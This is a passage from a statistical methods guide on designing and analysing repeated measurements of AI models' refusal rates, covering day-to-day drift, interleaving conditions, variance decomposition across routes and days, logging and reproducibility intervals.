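Identical settings are harder to achieve. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen model-route pairs rejected a temperature of 0. The evaluator can choose settings that every route accepts, or use different settings and report them as one of the differences between the routes. The number of parallel requests should also stay fixed, especially on the evaluator's own hardware, where those requests make up most of the load.

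### Interleaving the conditions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system prompt changes a model's refusal rate. They collect 4,000 responses with the old prompt on Monday and 4,000 with the new one on Tuesday. The refusal rate actually averages 80% with either prompt, but it drifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

The binomial standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16/4,000), or 0.9 points, so the evaluator will call any difference above 1.75 points significant. But the standard deviation of the difference between two days from drift alone is √2 × 3, or 4.2 points, so the evaluator will find a "significant" effect about 69% of the time instead of 5%. With 40,000 responses a day, the figure rises to about 90%.

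To deal with day-to-day drift at no extra cost, the evaluator's code sends each test prompt under both conditions within a few minutes, in random order, and then moves on to the next prompt in a shuffled list. Any change the provider makes that day then affects both conditions, and the difference between them has the standard error given by the formula, 0.9 points.

The code should shuffle the list again for every run, which avoids the confusion between order and day in Vasilyev's study.

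Interleaving removes only the drift that the conditions share, which is nearly all of it when comparing two system prompts on one model. Models from different companies may share no drift, in which case comparing them requires runs on more days, just as measuring a single rate does. Interleaving is still worthwhile then because it prevents all the low-traffic hours from going to one model.

### Dividing responses among days

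Let a test on one route collect N responses in total, split evenly over D days. Each day's rate has a variance of σ²day plus a sampling variance of at most p(1−p)/(N/D). Averaging over D independent days divides both terms by D:

variance of the average = σ²day/D + p(1−p)/N

The second term depends only on the total number of responses, so spreading them over more days doesn't increase it. The table shows the result for 8,000 responses, a refusal rate of 80% and a daily standard deviation of 3 points.

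| Days | Responses per day | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,000 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 800 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.8 |

Spreading the 8,000 responses over twenty days instead of one cuts the standard error by almost three quarters. Extra days can't reduce it below 0.45 points, the sampling error of 8,000 responses.

If days were free, the best plan would be to spread the test as thinly as possible. In practice each day costs something in staff time or setup. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of responses per day:

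n = √( p(1−p)/σ²day × cost of a day / cost of a response )

The first factor is the crossover n\* from the discussion of drift, here 178. If starting a day costs as much as 100 responses, the best number is about 133 responses a day; if it costs as much as 1,000, the best number is about 420. Few evaluators would want to run only 133 of 400 prompts, so a sensible plan is usually to run the full prompt set once a day, on as many days as they can afford.

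A few prompts should get a second response on the same day. Otherwise every repeat comes from a different day, and drift gets mixed into the estimate of sampling error. Cheng and colleagues used 1,100 responses to run all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. Compared with a simple random sample of 1,100 runs from the cohort, this partial repeat gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6% over all 16. But on agent tasks with up to two attempts per run, the same kind of interval was wider than the one from simple random sampling in 138 of 144 conditions.

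### Decision studies

The allocation rule is a simple case of generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the error in a score among sources such as raters, test items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to language models that score a Chinese-language exam. As the paper describes it, researchers first estimate the variance from each source in a generalizability study, then use those estimates in a decision study to choose the measurement conditions with the least error.

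The calculation divides each variance component by the number of conditions that the plan averages over. For R routes on D days, with N responses in total, this gives

variance = σ²route/R + σ²shared/D + σ²route×day/(RD) + p(1−p)/N

The first three terms come from the route, shared day and route-by-day effects described earlier. If the claim is only about the tested routes, the first term disappears.

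The best plan depends on the target. The plans below assume standard deviations of 2 points between routes, 1 point for day effects shared across routes and 2.8 points for route-by-day effects. The last two combine to 3 points a day on any one route, as before. Each plan has 400 responses per route per day and 8,000 in total.

| Plan | Standard error for the tested routes' average (points) | Standard error for routes in general (points) |
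| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 route, 20 days | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 routes, 5 days | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 routes, 2 days | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Going from one route to four barely affects the first column but removes much of the error in the second. But a separate rate for each of the four routes has a standard error of 1.6 points, because each is based on five days and 2,000 responses.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the method to judges and prompt wording. In its safety application, three judges labelled 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing also varied the judges' instructions and repeated the calls. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording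 of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%.

His decision study compared 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%. For a typical safety test, adding a second and third judge is therefore much better value than adding more repeats.

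Messing's model has no term for the day or the route, and his repeats are just repeated calls, so his results can't show whether judges matter more than days. His figure for judges also comes from only three judges. An evaluator can send stored responses to another judge at any time but can't collect responses from a day that has passed, so it makes sense to spend the initial budget on days and add judges later if the level of the rate matters.

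### The pilot and the minimum number of days

A pilot supplies the variance estimates for the decision study and exposes faults before the full study begins. Zhu and Zhang required 99% of a model's rankings to be identical the next day, but same-day agreement was only about 80%, so the threshold could not be met. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have revealed the problem.

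Their pilot checks also found four cases in which a provider's documentation was wrong about a setting. One provider exceeded a documented limit on response length 39-fold. In another failed attempt, the setting that turns off a model's reasoning never reached the provider, and all 100 responses were unusable. A pilot should test every setting on every route by examining the responses.

How precisely a pilot can estimate drift depends on the number of days it covers, and days are harder to add than calls. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true daily standard deviation when the observed one is 3 points. The intervals assume that daily rates are normally distributed and that sampling error is small enough to ignore.

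| Days | 95% interval for the daily standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 to 96 |
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Two days can reveal a large change but give no usable estimate of drift. Five days are about the minimum for a rough one, and ten are much better. Pilot days can count towards the main test if the prompts, settings and code stay the same, so a five-day pilot needn't delay anything. An evaluator who can't test on five days should use a cautious value for σday from earlier tests and state that it is an assumption.

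### Spacing the days

The allocation rule assumes independent days. Suppose instead that the effects of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day. Twenty consecutive days then reduce the between-day variance only as much as seven independent days would. Seven runs spaced three days apart, over almost the same period, reduce it as much as nearly six independent days would. Spacing the runs therefore cuts the test days from twenty to seven with little loss of precision.

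Testing every third day also covers every day of the week in three weeks, which protects against bias from a weekly cycle. It is less clear whether such cycles exist. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics question to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-run drift but attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, with a total swing of 14 points. They recommend evenly spaced measurements over at least one full week.

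The paper's own figures cast doubt on the cycles. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068, from sampling alone. The reported strength of the cycles implies a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves almost nothing for variation over time, although the data would still be compatible with a real standard deviation of up to about 3 points. The analysis also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would look significant by chance, and six did.

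Covering whole weeks is easy enough to do anyway. The time of day should also vary at random, within the hours when the evaluator might plausibly run a repeat. If a repeat would take an hour, each run should also take about an hour and start at a random time. Spreading every run over a full day would average out hourly changes that would still affect a one-hour repeat.

### What to log

The log needs enough detail for someone to work out later why results differed between two days. Zhu and Zhang record most of the fields below for every call.

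| Record | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Shows when an alias moves to another version |
| Provider that answered, with the router's settings | Allows a separate rate for each route |
| System fingerprint, even if empty | May show a change in the serving configuration |
| Time before and after the call, in UTC | Links a change to an outage or release note |
| Exact request as sent, including all settings | Reveals settings that the client software dropped |
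| Token counts | Can reveal hidden instructions |
| Errors, status codes, reason for stopping, number of retries | Separates failures, filters and cut-off replies |
| Complete raw response | Allows another judge to score it later |

As explained earlier, a dated model name is better than an alias. OpenAI's fingerprint is less reliable. It took 19 different values during one day of Zhu and Zhang's tests, so a new value does not mean the model has changed.

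Evaluators who run models on their own hardware should also record a hash of the weights, the type of graphics processor and the serving software's configuration. Suzuki built a pipeline to give identical output every time, but its output still changed with the type of processor and the software's scheduling settings.

### Failed calls and filtered responses

The plan should distinguish technical failures from calls blocked by a content filter. If a call times out or hits a rate limit, the code can retry it a fixed number of times on the same day before recording it as missing. A blocked call is a result, since an ordinary user would have received the same refusal. It needs its own label so that the evaluator can calculate the rate with and without blocked calls.

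Client code that retries every error can erase this difference. If a filter blocks a certain request half the time and the code makes up to three attempts, the measured refusal rate for that request falls from 50% to 12.5%, assuming the model complies whenever the request reaches it.

Malformed and truncated responses should stay in the data as well. One model in Zhu and Zhang's tests returned the wrong format for the same request in all ten runs. Dropping invalid responses would have removed that prompt from every run, with no obvious change in the reported number of prompts.

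Failures can also cluster on particular days. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated a GPT-4.1 agent task on five days and found fairly stable performance, but it compared only successful runs. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. The paper describes this as normal fluctuation, which may well be right, but averages over successful runs would not show a provider problem that made runs fail outright.

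The simplest protection against missing responses is to report bounds on the refusal rate. If a share m of the responses is missing and the refusal rate among the rest is r, the rate for all responses lies between (1−m)r and (1−m)r + m. With 6% missing and 80% refusals among the rest, the range is 75.2% to 81.2%. When the missing share differs a lot between days, the evaluator should compare these ranges before concluding that the rate has drifted.

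Tschisgale and Wulff lost a whole day of data to technical problems and filled the gap with the overall average. This hardly matters in a series of 88 days, but in a five-day test it would lower the estimated variance between days by a quarter, because the filled-in value is exactly the mean. It's better to leave the gap or add a day at the end of the schedule.

### A rule for model changes

A provider may announce a new version during the test. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as a change and what to do about it, so that nobody chooses where to split the results after seeing the rates.

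A reasonable rule is to count a change if the provider announces one for the tested model or route, or if the returned model name changes. Runs before and after the change form separate series, and a run in progress during the change belongs to neither. The evaluator then either continues until the new series has the planned minimum number of days or stops and reports only the old version. A sudden jump in the refusal rate alone doesn't count as a change. In that case, the evaluator completes the schedule, publishes the daily rates and labels any later split of the data as exploratory.

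The budget should include spare days for this. If the version changes after six of ten planned days, with 400 responses a day and the drift assumed above, the old version's rate has a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the planned 1.1. Only four days are then left for testing the new version.

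## Estimating how much each source contributes

After the last test day, the evaluator has one refusal rate for each route on each day. The table shows an invented example with three routes, five days and 1,600 responses per run (four to each of the 400 prompts in the earlier example). All figures are percentages.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Route mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
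| Route A | 88 | 80 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 83 |
| Route B | 83 | 78 | 81 | 81 | 77 | 80 |
| Route C | 81 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 73 | 77 |
| Day mean | 84 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 76 | 80 |

Route A has the highest rate and route C the lowest on every day. Every route's rate is highest on day 1 and lowest on day 5. Both route and day seem to affect the rate, and an analysis of variance can estimate how much each contributes. Its results are in squared percentage points because a variance is the square of a standard deviation.

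### Testing one route for overdispersion

Route B's rates run from 77% to 83%. Before estimating its drift, it's worth checking whether chance alone could produce that much spread. At a rate of 80%, a run of 1,600 responses has a binomial standard error of 1 point, and so a variance of 1.0 squared point. The test adds up the squared distances of the daily rates from their mean and divides by that variance:

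X² = (3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 3²)/1.0 = 24

If binomial sampling were the only source of variation, X² would follow a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of days because the mean comes from the same data. It would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The probability of a value of 24 or more is about 0.00008, so route B is clearly overdispersed. Its daily rates have six times the variance that binomial sampling predicts.

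Even a weak correlation between responses from the same day can inflate the variance of the measured rate. If each pair of the n responses has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n−1)ρ times what it would be if the responses were independent. With 1,600 responses, a correlation of 0.003 makes the variance about six times as large.

Ignoring correlation among repeated judgements can make intervals unreliable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated judgements of the same answers to estimate how often a model judge wrongly accepts an answer. Intervals from a binomial model missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation among the judgements, did much better but still missed in 9 of 21 settings on the harder of two benchmarks.

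Using the binomial variance makes the test cautious. All five runs used the same prompts, so the sampling variance is only 0.21 squared points (0.46²), and using this fixed-prompt variance instead raises X² to 115. The conclusion for route B is the same with either variance. But if the daily standard deviation were 1 point, five runs would give a significant result only about 10% of the time with the binomial variance, compared with about 80% of the time with the fixed-prompt variance.

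A small test can easily miss drift. If route B had produced the same five rates from 100 responses each, the binomial variance would be 16 squared points and X² would be only 1.5.

### Separating routes from days

A two-way analysis of variance compares the spread of the route means, the spread of the day means and the variation that neither explains.

The first step is to square each route mean's distance from the overall mean of 80, add up the squares and multiply by five, since each route mean covers five days. This gives 5 × (3² + 0² + 3²) = 90. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of routes, gives a mean square of 45.

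The same calculation for days gives 3 × (4² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 4²) = 120. Dividing by 4 gives a mean square of 30.

To calculate the residuals, we predict each rate by adding its route mean and day mean and subtracting the overall mean. The prediction for route A on day 1 is 83 + 84 − 80 = 87, and the actual rate is 88, so the residual is 1 point. The squares of all fifteen residuals add up to 10. Dividing by (3−1) × (5−1) = 8 gives a mean square of 1.25.

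The mean squares for routes and days aren't yet variance components, because residual variation also spreads the means apart. Let E be the residual variance, which combines the route-by-day effect with sampling error. A route mean averages five residuals, so the route means have a variance of Var(R) + E/5. (The shared day effects shift all three means equally and cancel.) The route mean square is five times the variance of the route means, and similar reasoning applies to days:

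| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes | 2 | 45 | 5 Var(R) + E |
| Days | 4 | 30 | 3 Var(D) + E |
| Residual | 8 | 1.25 | E = Var(RD) + v/n |

Solving for the components gives

Var(R) = (45 − 1.25)/5 = 8.75

Var(D) = (30 − 1.25)/3 = 9.58

Var(RD) = 1.25 − 0.21 = 1.04

With one run per route per day, the rates alone can't separate a route-by-day effect from sampling error, so the last line needs information from outside the table of rates. The same problem arises in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which models the success of AI agents across tasks, because its data rarely repeat the same combination of task, model and agent software. Here the sampling variance, 0.21, comes from the repeated responses within each run. Using the binomial variance of 1.0 instead would reduce the route-by-day component from 1.04 to 0.25.

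| Source | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route | 8.75 | 3.0 | 45% |
| Day, shared by all routes | 9.58 | 3.1 | 49% |
| Route-by-day | 1.04 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Sampling error | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Total | 19.58 | 4.4 | 100% |

The total describes a single run on a random day through a random route. Its standard deviation is 4.43 points, more than four times the binomial standard error. Even unlimited responses per run would reduce it only to 4.40.

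Each source's share of the variance depends on the question and the size of the runs. For someone who always uses the same route, route differences add no variance, and the shared day effect accounts for 88% of what remains. With 100 responses per run instead of 1,600, sampling error would make up about 15% of the total variance instead of 1%.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the same method to separate a model's preferences from the effects of how researchers measure them. It warns that readers can't interpret a variance share unless they know what the calculation gives when there is no effect. In this example, if the routes did not differ, the estimated route component would exceed 0.53 squared points only 5% of the time. The actual estimate is more than 16 times that threshold.

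The evaluator tests for an effect by dividing its mean square by the residual mean square. The ratio is 36 for routes (p = 0.0001) and 24 for days (p = 0.0002). Dividing by the sampling error instead would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *STAT 516 Lec 08* (Gregory, 2026) gives an example in which four laboratory machines each measured blood fat twice a day on four days, and the differences among the machines changed from day to day. The correct test for days divides the day mean square by the machine-by-day mean square, which gives p = 0.025. Dividing by the variance between paired readings gives p = 0.000003, the figure that the statistics program R prints by default.

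### How uncertain the components are

Route B's five rates have a variance of 24/4 = 6 squared points, so their standard deviation is 2.4 points. To get a 95% interval for the true value, we divide the sum of squares by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-square distribution and take square roots:

√(24/11.14) = 1.5 and √(24/0.484) = 7.0

If the daily rates are roughly normal and independent, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.0 points. Removing sampling error lowers the bottom of that range to 1.4 and leaves the top unchanged.

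A component such as Var(R) comes from the difference between two mean squares, so its interval is only approximate. Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects* uses Satterthwaite's method, which treats the component as if it followed a chi-square distribution with these degrees of freedom:

(MS₁ − MS₂)² / (MS₁²/f₁ + MS₂²/f₂)

MS₁ and MS₂ are the two mean squares, and f₁ and f₂ are their degrees of freedom. For days, the result is 3.7 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 9.5 points for the standard deviation. For routes, it is 1.9 degrees of freedom and an interval of about 1.5 to 20 points.

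The interval for day-to-day variation uses fifteen runs instead of the five from route B alone, but it is no narrower relative to its estimate. All three routes ran on the same five days, so the fifteen runs include only five draws of the shared day effect.

Days and routes both contribute much more than sampling error, since even the lower limits of their intervals are at least three times the sampling error of 0.46 points. The intervals are too wide to show whether days, with a share of 49%, contribute more than routes, with 45%.

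### Why two or three routes tell so little

Three routes give only a rough estimate of the route component, which changes considerably when we repeat the analysis with one route left out. It is 4.2 squared points for A and B, 4.3 for B and C, and 17.8 for A and C. An evaluator who tested only two routes could therefore have found a standard deviation of about 2 points or about 4.2, depending on the pair.

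Messing similarly left out each of his three judges in turn, and the judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83%.

More test days wouldn't help much. Even if the evaluator tested for years and found that the long-run rates were exactly 83%, 80% and 77%, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among routes would still be about 1.6 to 19 points, hardly narrower than the interval from five days. The interval is wide because only three routes were tested, so narrowing it much would require testing more routes.

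The uncertainty is worse when the estimated variance component is small. In Purdue University's worked example, three operators each measured 20 manufactured parts twice. The estimated variance among operators was 0.015, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.002 to 270,781.

In *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, Gomes (2022) simulated data with 3, 5 and 10 groups and found that estimates of the variance among groups tended to be too low, especially with few groups. He used 10,000 simulated data sets for each combination of group number and sample size. Low estimates are expected with three routes. If the routes are random draws from a normal distribution and other errors are negligible, about 63% of studies will underestimate the variance among routes, while a few will overestimate it by a lot.

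Statisticians disagree about how many groups a random effect needs. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) gives the usual minimum as five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. It recommends starting with a random effect however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the estimated variance is zero. But its simulations concern estimates of an average effect across groups and treat the variance among groups as a nuisance parameter, whereas an evaluator who wants to know how much routes differ in general needs to estimate that variance.

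*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this well. It compares six models, reports the variance between them as indicative rather than precise, and limits its other conclusions to those six.

It is usually best to treat two or three routes as a fixed list. Messing treats judges this way because evaluators choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of judges. In the example, the results would be 83%, 80% and 77%, and the day and residual components would stay the same.

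### Negative estimates and missing runs

The formulas can produce a negative variance estimate. If the day mean square were 0.8, the estimated day component would be (0.8 − 1.25)/3 = −0.15. This can happen by chance when the true component or the study is small. In a study with three routes, five days and no shared day effect, the estimated day component is negative 54% of the time. If the true standard deviation between routes is 1 point and the residual variance is the same as in the example, the estimated route component is still negative in about 18% of studies of this size.

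Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero, which is reasonable if nobody takes the zero as proof that the source has no effect. But anyone averaging drift estimates over many models should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

Most software avoids negative values by using restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which Gregory calls the state of the art. REML finds the variances, none below zero, that make the observed differences among the rates most probable. It is "restricted" because it uses only differences that don't depend on the overall mean. For route B, ordinary maximum likelihood would divide the sum of squares by five and get 4.8, while REML divides by four and gets 6. Dividing by five gives estimates that are too low on average because the mean is calculated from the same five rates.

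When every route has a run on every day and no component is negative, REML gives the same results as the analysis of variance. Fitting `rate ~ 1 + (1 | route) + (1 | day)` to the example in the R package lme4 returns the same 8.75, 9.58 and 1.25.

If a component would be negative, REML sets it to zero and adjusts the others. In Purdue University's example, the operator-by-part component changes from −0.14 to 0, and the residual variance falls from 0.99 to 0.88. Software may report this as a singular fit. The documentation of glmmTMB, another R package, lists too few groups as a common cause.

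REML is most useful when runs are missing, because it still works when the simple mean-square formulas no longer apply. Suppose route C's provider had an outage on day 1. The plain average of its other four rates is 76%, a point lower than before, only because rates were high on every route that day. A model that estimates routes and days together allows for this. With both treated as fixed, it puts route C back at exactly 77%, because the rate predicted from the other runs happens to equal the missing 81%.

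Neither method can correct for outages related to the refusal rate, for example if a provider's filter crashes on the days it blocks the most requests.

### Logistic mixed models

As noted earlier, the additive model works well in the middle of the scale but badly close to 0% or 100%. It also works badly when runs are small. A logistic mixed model avoids these problems by using the individual labels. It belongs to a class that Ly, Christensen and colleagues describe in their guide to lme4, in which the outcome can be binary and its mean is a nonlinear function of the effects. For refusals, the model is

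log(p/(1−p)) = μ + prompt + R + D + RD

where p is the probability that a given prompt gets a refusal through a given route on a given day. The left side is the logit, or log-odds. Each random effect has its own variance, as before, but on the log-odds scale.

On this scale, the same effect changes the rate by more or fewer percentage points depending on the starting rate. A rise from 80% to 83% increases the log-odds by 0.20. The same increase starting from 98% raises the rate by less than half a point. Effects shrink in this way as the rate nears 100%, so the model can't predict a rate above that.

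The size of an effect also depends on whether the statistical model includes prompt effects. In the 400-prompt example, only 60 prompts have a refusal probability other than 0 or 1. To raise the overall refusal rate from 80% to 83%, the probability for those 60 must rise from 33% to 53%, a shift of 0.83 in log-odds. In a model without prompt effects, the same change is a shift of only 0.20. Route effects from two studies are therefore not comparable if only one study's model includes prompt effects.

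Sampling error changes its role too. The variance of a binary label follows from its probability, so there is no separate residual to estimate. To calculate shares, analysts imagine a continuous score behind each label, with random variation that follows a logistic distribution. The variance of that distribution is always π²/3, or 3.29. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to calculate how much variation in review quality comes from differences among the papers under review:

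share = σ²/(σ² + π²/3)

This is a share of the variance of one response, not of a run's rate. In the three-route example, a standard deviation of 3 points between routes is about 0.19 on the log-odds scale, a variance of 0.034. Even with prompt differences left out of the total, routes would account for only about 1% of the variance of one response, compared with 45% of the variance of a run's rate in the same data. As with the variance among hosts, the small share does not justify ignoring routes.

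Published shares can be hard to interpret for this reason. *RefusalBench* reports a variance between prompts of 0.405 on the log-odds scale and attributes 2.2% of the total outcome variance to prompts. The formula above would give 11%, so the 2.2% must come from a different calculation.

Switching to the logit scale doesn't necessarily change the main conclusion. Messing repeated his analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with a logit link. Differences among questions remained the largest component at 71.4%, while the share for prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. For the three-route data, the linear analysis is adequate and easier to explain.

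### A published decomposition across seven providers

*Same Text, Different Numbers*, the comparison of seven providers mentioned earlier, applied the two-way analysis to a much larger table, with texts in place of days and providers in place of routes. The texts were 1,946 earnings calls, scored on thirteen measures such as sentiment and climate risk. On average, texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance, lasting differences among providers for 33.4%, and the residual for 32.2%.

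The providers are different models, so the 33.4% includes differences in training as well as in serving. The share for routes to one named model would probably be much smaller, because those routes are at least advertised as serving the same weights.

The provider share is also uncertain, because there are only seven providers. If we treat the seven as a random sample, a 95% interval for the provider share would run from about 17% to 71% for a measure with these average shares. The number of texts has almost no effect on this interval.

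The averages hide large differences among measures. Texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 4% for the specificity ratio, which is the number of specific words, such as names and dates, divided by text length. The 4% is surprising for what looks like a simple counting task. The variance components showed where the models disagreed, but the researchers found the cause only by reading the responses. The models' figures for text length ranged from about a tenth of the true word count to more than twice it. Replacing those figures with the true count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

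Each model scored each text only once, so the residual mixes random variation with lasting differences in how a model scores a particular text. Repeated responses would separate the two, but only if researchers also record when they collected each response. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) used 12,000 responses and attributed 10.6% to 33.7% of the variance to variation within a model. According to the paper, this component combines sampling noise with factors such as server load and API version. A term for the day could have partly separated them.

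## Building the reproducibility interval

### One route on several days

The simplest reproducibility interval treats each day's rate as a single observation. If D daily rates have mean r̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the rate on a new day is

r̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/D)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom. In the three-route example, route B has five daily rates with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2.45 points. For five days t is 2.78, so the interval is 80 ± 7.4 points, or 72.6% to 87.4%. The binomial interval from a single run is only about ±2 points. Day 1's runs from 81.2% to 84.8% and contains none of the other four rates.

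In *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, Contini, Spence and Stanley explain the square root with a hypothetical blood test. One study averages results from 100 people, and a planned second study will average results from 200. The variance among people is 225, so the averages have variances of 225/100 = 2.25 and 225/200 = 1.125. The variance of the difference between the averages is the sum of these, 3.375. For daily rates, the new run has a variance of s² and the mean of the old ones has a variance of s²/D, so the difference between them has a variance of s²(1 + 1/D).

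Their interval allows only for random sampling and leaves out laboratory errors. Daily rates vary because of both drift and sampling error, so s already includes both and the formula needs no separate term for sampling.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) shows why the run has to be the unit of analysis. It reports eight runs of a 120-task test on a hosted model, all with identical starting samples and random seeds. Each run had its own offset, which affected all replicas in that run, and the offsets had a standard deviation of 1.63 solved tasks. Averaging three replicas from the same run therefore reduced the standard error only from 1.86 tasks to 1.71.

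Replacing t with 1.96, as many people would, lowers the coverage from 95% to 88% with five days, because s is itself uncertain. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) warns that the normal approximation can mislead even with ten random seeds, where coverage would be about 92%.

Even with the right t, the 95% coverage is an average over many five-day studies. In about 9% of them, s is less than half the true standard deviation, and the interval then contains at most 87% of future rates. The evaluator can't tell from the five rates whether this has happened.

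If the repeat averages results over m days, the square root becomes √(1/m + 1/D). A three-day repeat on route B should give an average within 5.0 points of 80%. The formula also assumes that each new run has as many responses as the old ones. A repeat with only 100 responses has extra sampling variance of v/100 − v/1,600, or about 3.1 squared points in the example. Adding this under the square root and keeping the same t gives a cautious interval of ±8.9 points.

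### Several routes

If the list of routes is fixed, the evaluator can apply the same formula to each route separately. This gives intervals of 83 ± 12.5 points for route A and 77 ± 9.4 for route C. Five days of data are too few to tell reliably whether A really drifts more than B. If the evaluator assumes that all three routes drift equally, pooling their variances gives an interval of ±9.5 points around each route's mean.

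A repeat through an unlisted route needs the variance components. With R routes on D days, the variance of the difference between the new rate and the old overall mean is

Var(R)(1 + 1/R) + Var(D)(1 + 1/D) + E(1 + 1/(RD))

where E is the residual variance. For the example, this is 8.75 × 4/3 + 9.58 × 6/5 + 1.25 × 16/15 = 24.5 squared points, and its square root is 4.95 points.

The right multiplier is less obvious, because the components rest on different amounts of evidence. Satterthwaite's method, described above for a single component, also works for a sum. The first step is to rewrite the variance in terms of the mean squares, which are independent of each other:

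(4/15) × 45 + (2/5) × 30 + (2/5) × 1.25 = 12 + 12 + 0.5

These terms have 2, 4 and 8 degrees of freedom. The effective number for the sum is

24.5² / (12²/2 + 12²/4 + 0.5²/8) = 5.6

For 5.6 degrees of freedom, t is about 2.50, so the interval is 80 ± 12.4 points. NIST cautions that the usual multiplier of 2, which would give ±9.9 here, may be inadequate when there are fewer than about 11 effective degrees of freedom.

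The method is an approximation, and a poor one when a component has as few as two degrees of freedom. *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation* (2024) derives a correction for few degrees of freedom, and *An Improved Satterthwaite Effective Degrees of Freedom Correction for Weighted Syntheses* (2025) extends it to weighted sums like this one. Neither correction can make up for having only three routes. If we leave out one route and repeat the calculation, the interval is ±11.8 points with routes A and B, ±11.2 with B and C, and ±25 with A and C, which puts its upper end above 100%.

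An evaluator may want the long-run mean instead of the next rate. For the average of the three tested routes, only days are a source of error, apart from sampling. The five day means have a standard deviation of 3.16 points, so the confidence interval is 80 ± 2.78 × 3.16/√5, or 80 ± 3.9. If the claim covers the whole population of routes, the variance is

Var(R)/R + Var(D)/D + E/(RD) = 4.92

This has 4.4 effective degrees of freedom, and the interval is 80 ± 5.9 points.

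| Question | Interval (points) |
| --- | --- |
| What will one new day give through route B? | 80 ± 7.4 |
| What will one new day give through an unlisted route? | 80 ± 12.4 |
| What do these three routes average in the long run? | 80 ± 3.9 |
| What do routes in general average in the long run? | 80 ± 5.9 |

Pooling all 24,000 responses into one binomial interval gives 80 ± 0.5 points. That interval is not an answer to any of these questions, and only one of the fifteen runs has a rate inside it. It is too wide even for the average over those same days and routes, because the prompts are fixed and sampling error alone would give about ±0.2.

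### The reproducibility limit

ISO summarises the same variation as a difference between two single results. Its reproducibility limit is the largest difference to expect, with 95% probability, between two results obtained under reproducibility conditions. Each result has the total standard deviation σ, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the limit is

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

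In the example, σ is 4.43 points and the limit is 12.3 points. The limit is close to the ±12.4 above only by coincidence. The limit compares two single runs and treats σ as known, while the interval compares one run with a mean of fifteen and allows for uncertainty in σ.

Each combination of changed conditions has its own limit.

| What differs between the two runs | Standard deviation of one run (points) | Limit (points) |
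| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| The day | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| The route | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| The day and the route | 4.4 | 12.3 |

ISO calls the first of these the repeatability limit. The others are intermediate or reproducibility limits, which use the same variances as before, without the terms that both runs share.

These limits are too narrow for a σ estimated from only fifteen runs. For true 95% coverage with the example's estimate of σ, Satterthwaite's method raises the multiplier from 2.77 to about 3.48 and the last limit to 15.4 points. ISO accepts the simpler version because it uses the limit to judge whether chance could explain a difference, and it calls larger differences "suspect". That's reasonable for a first check, but a vendor or regulator who wants to reject a result should use the wider limit.

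### Rare failures

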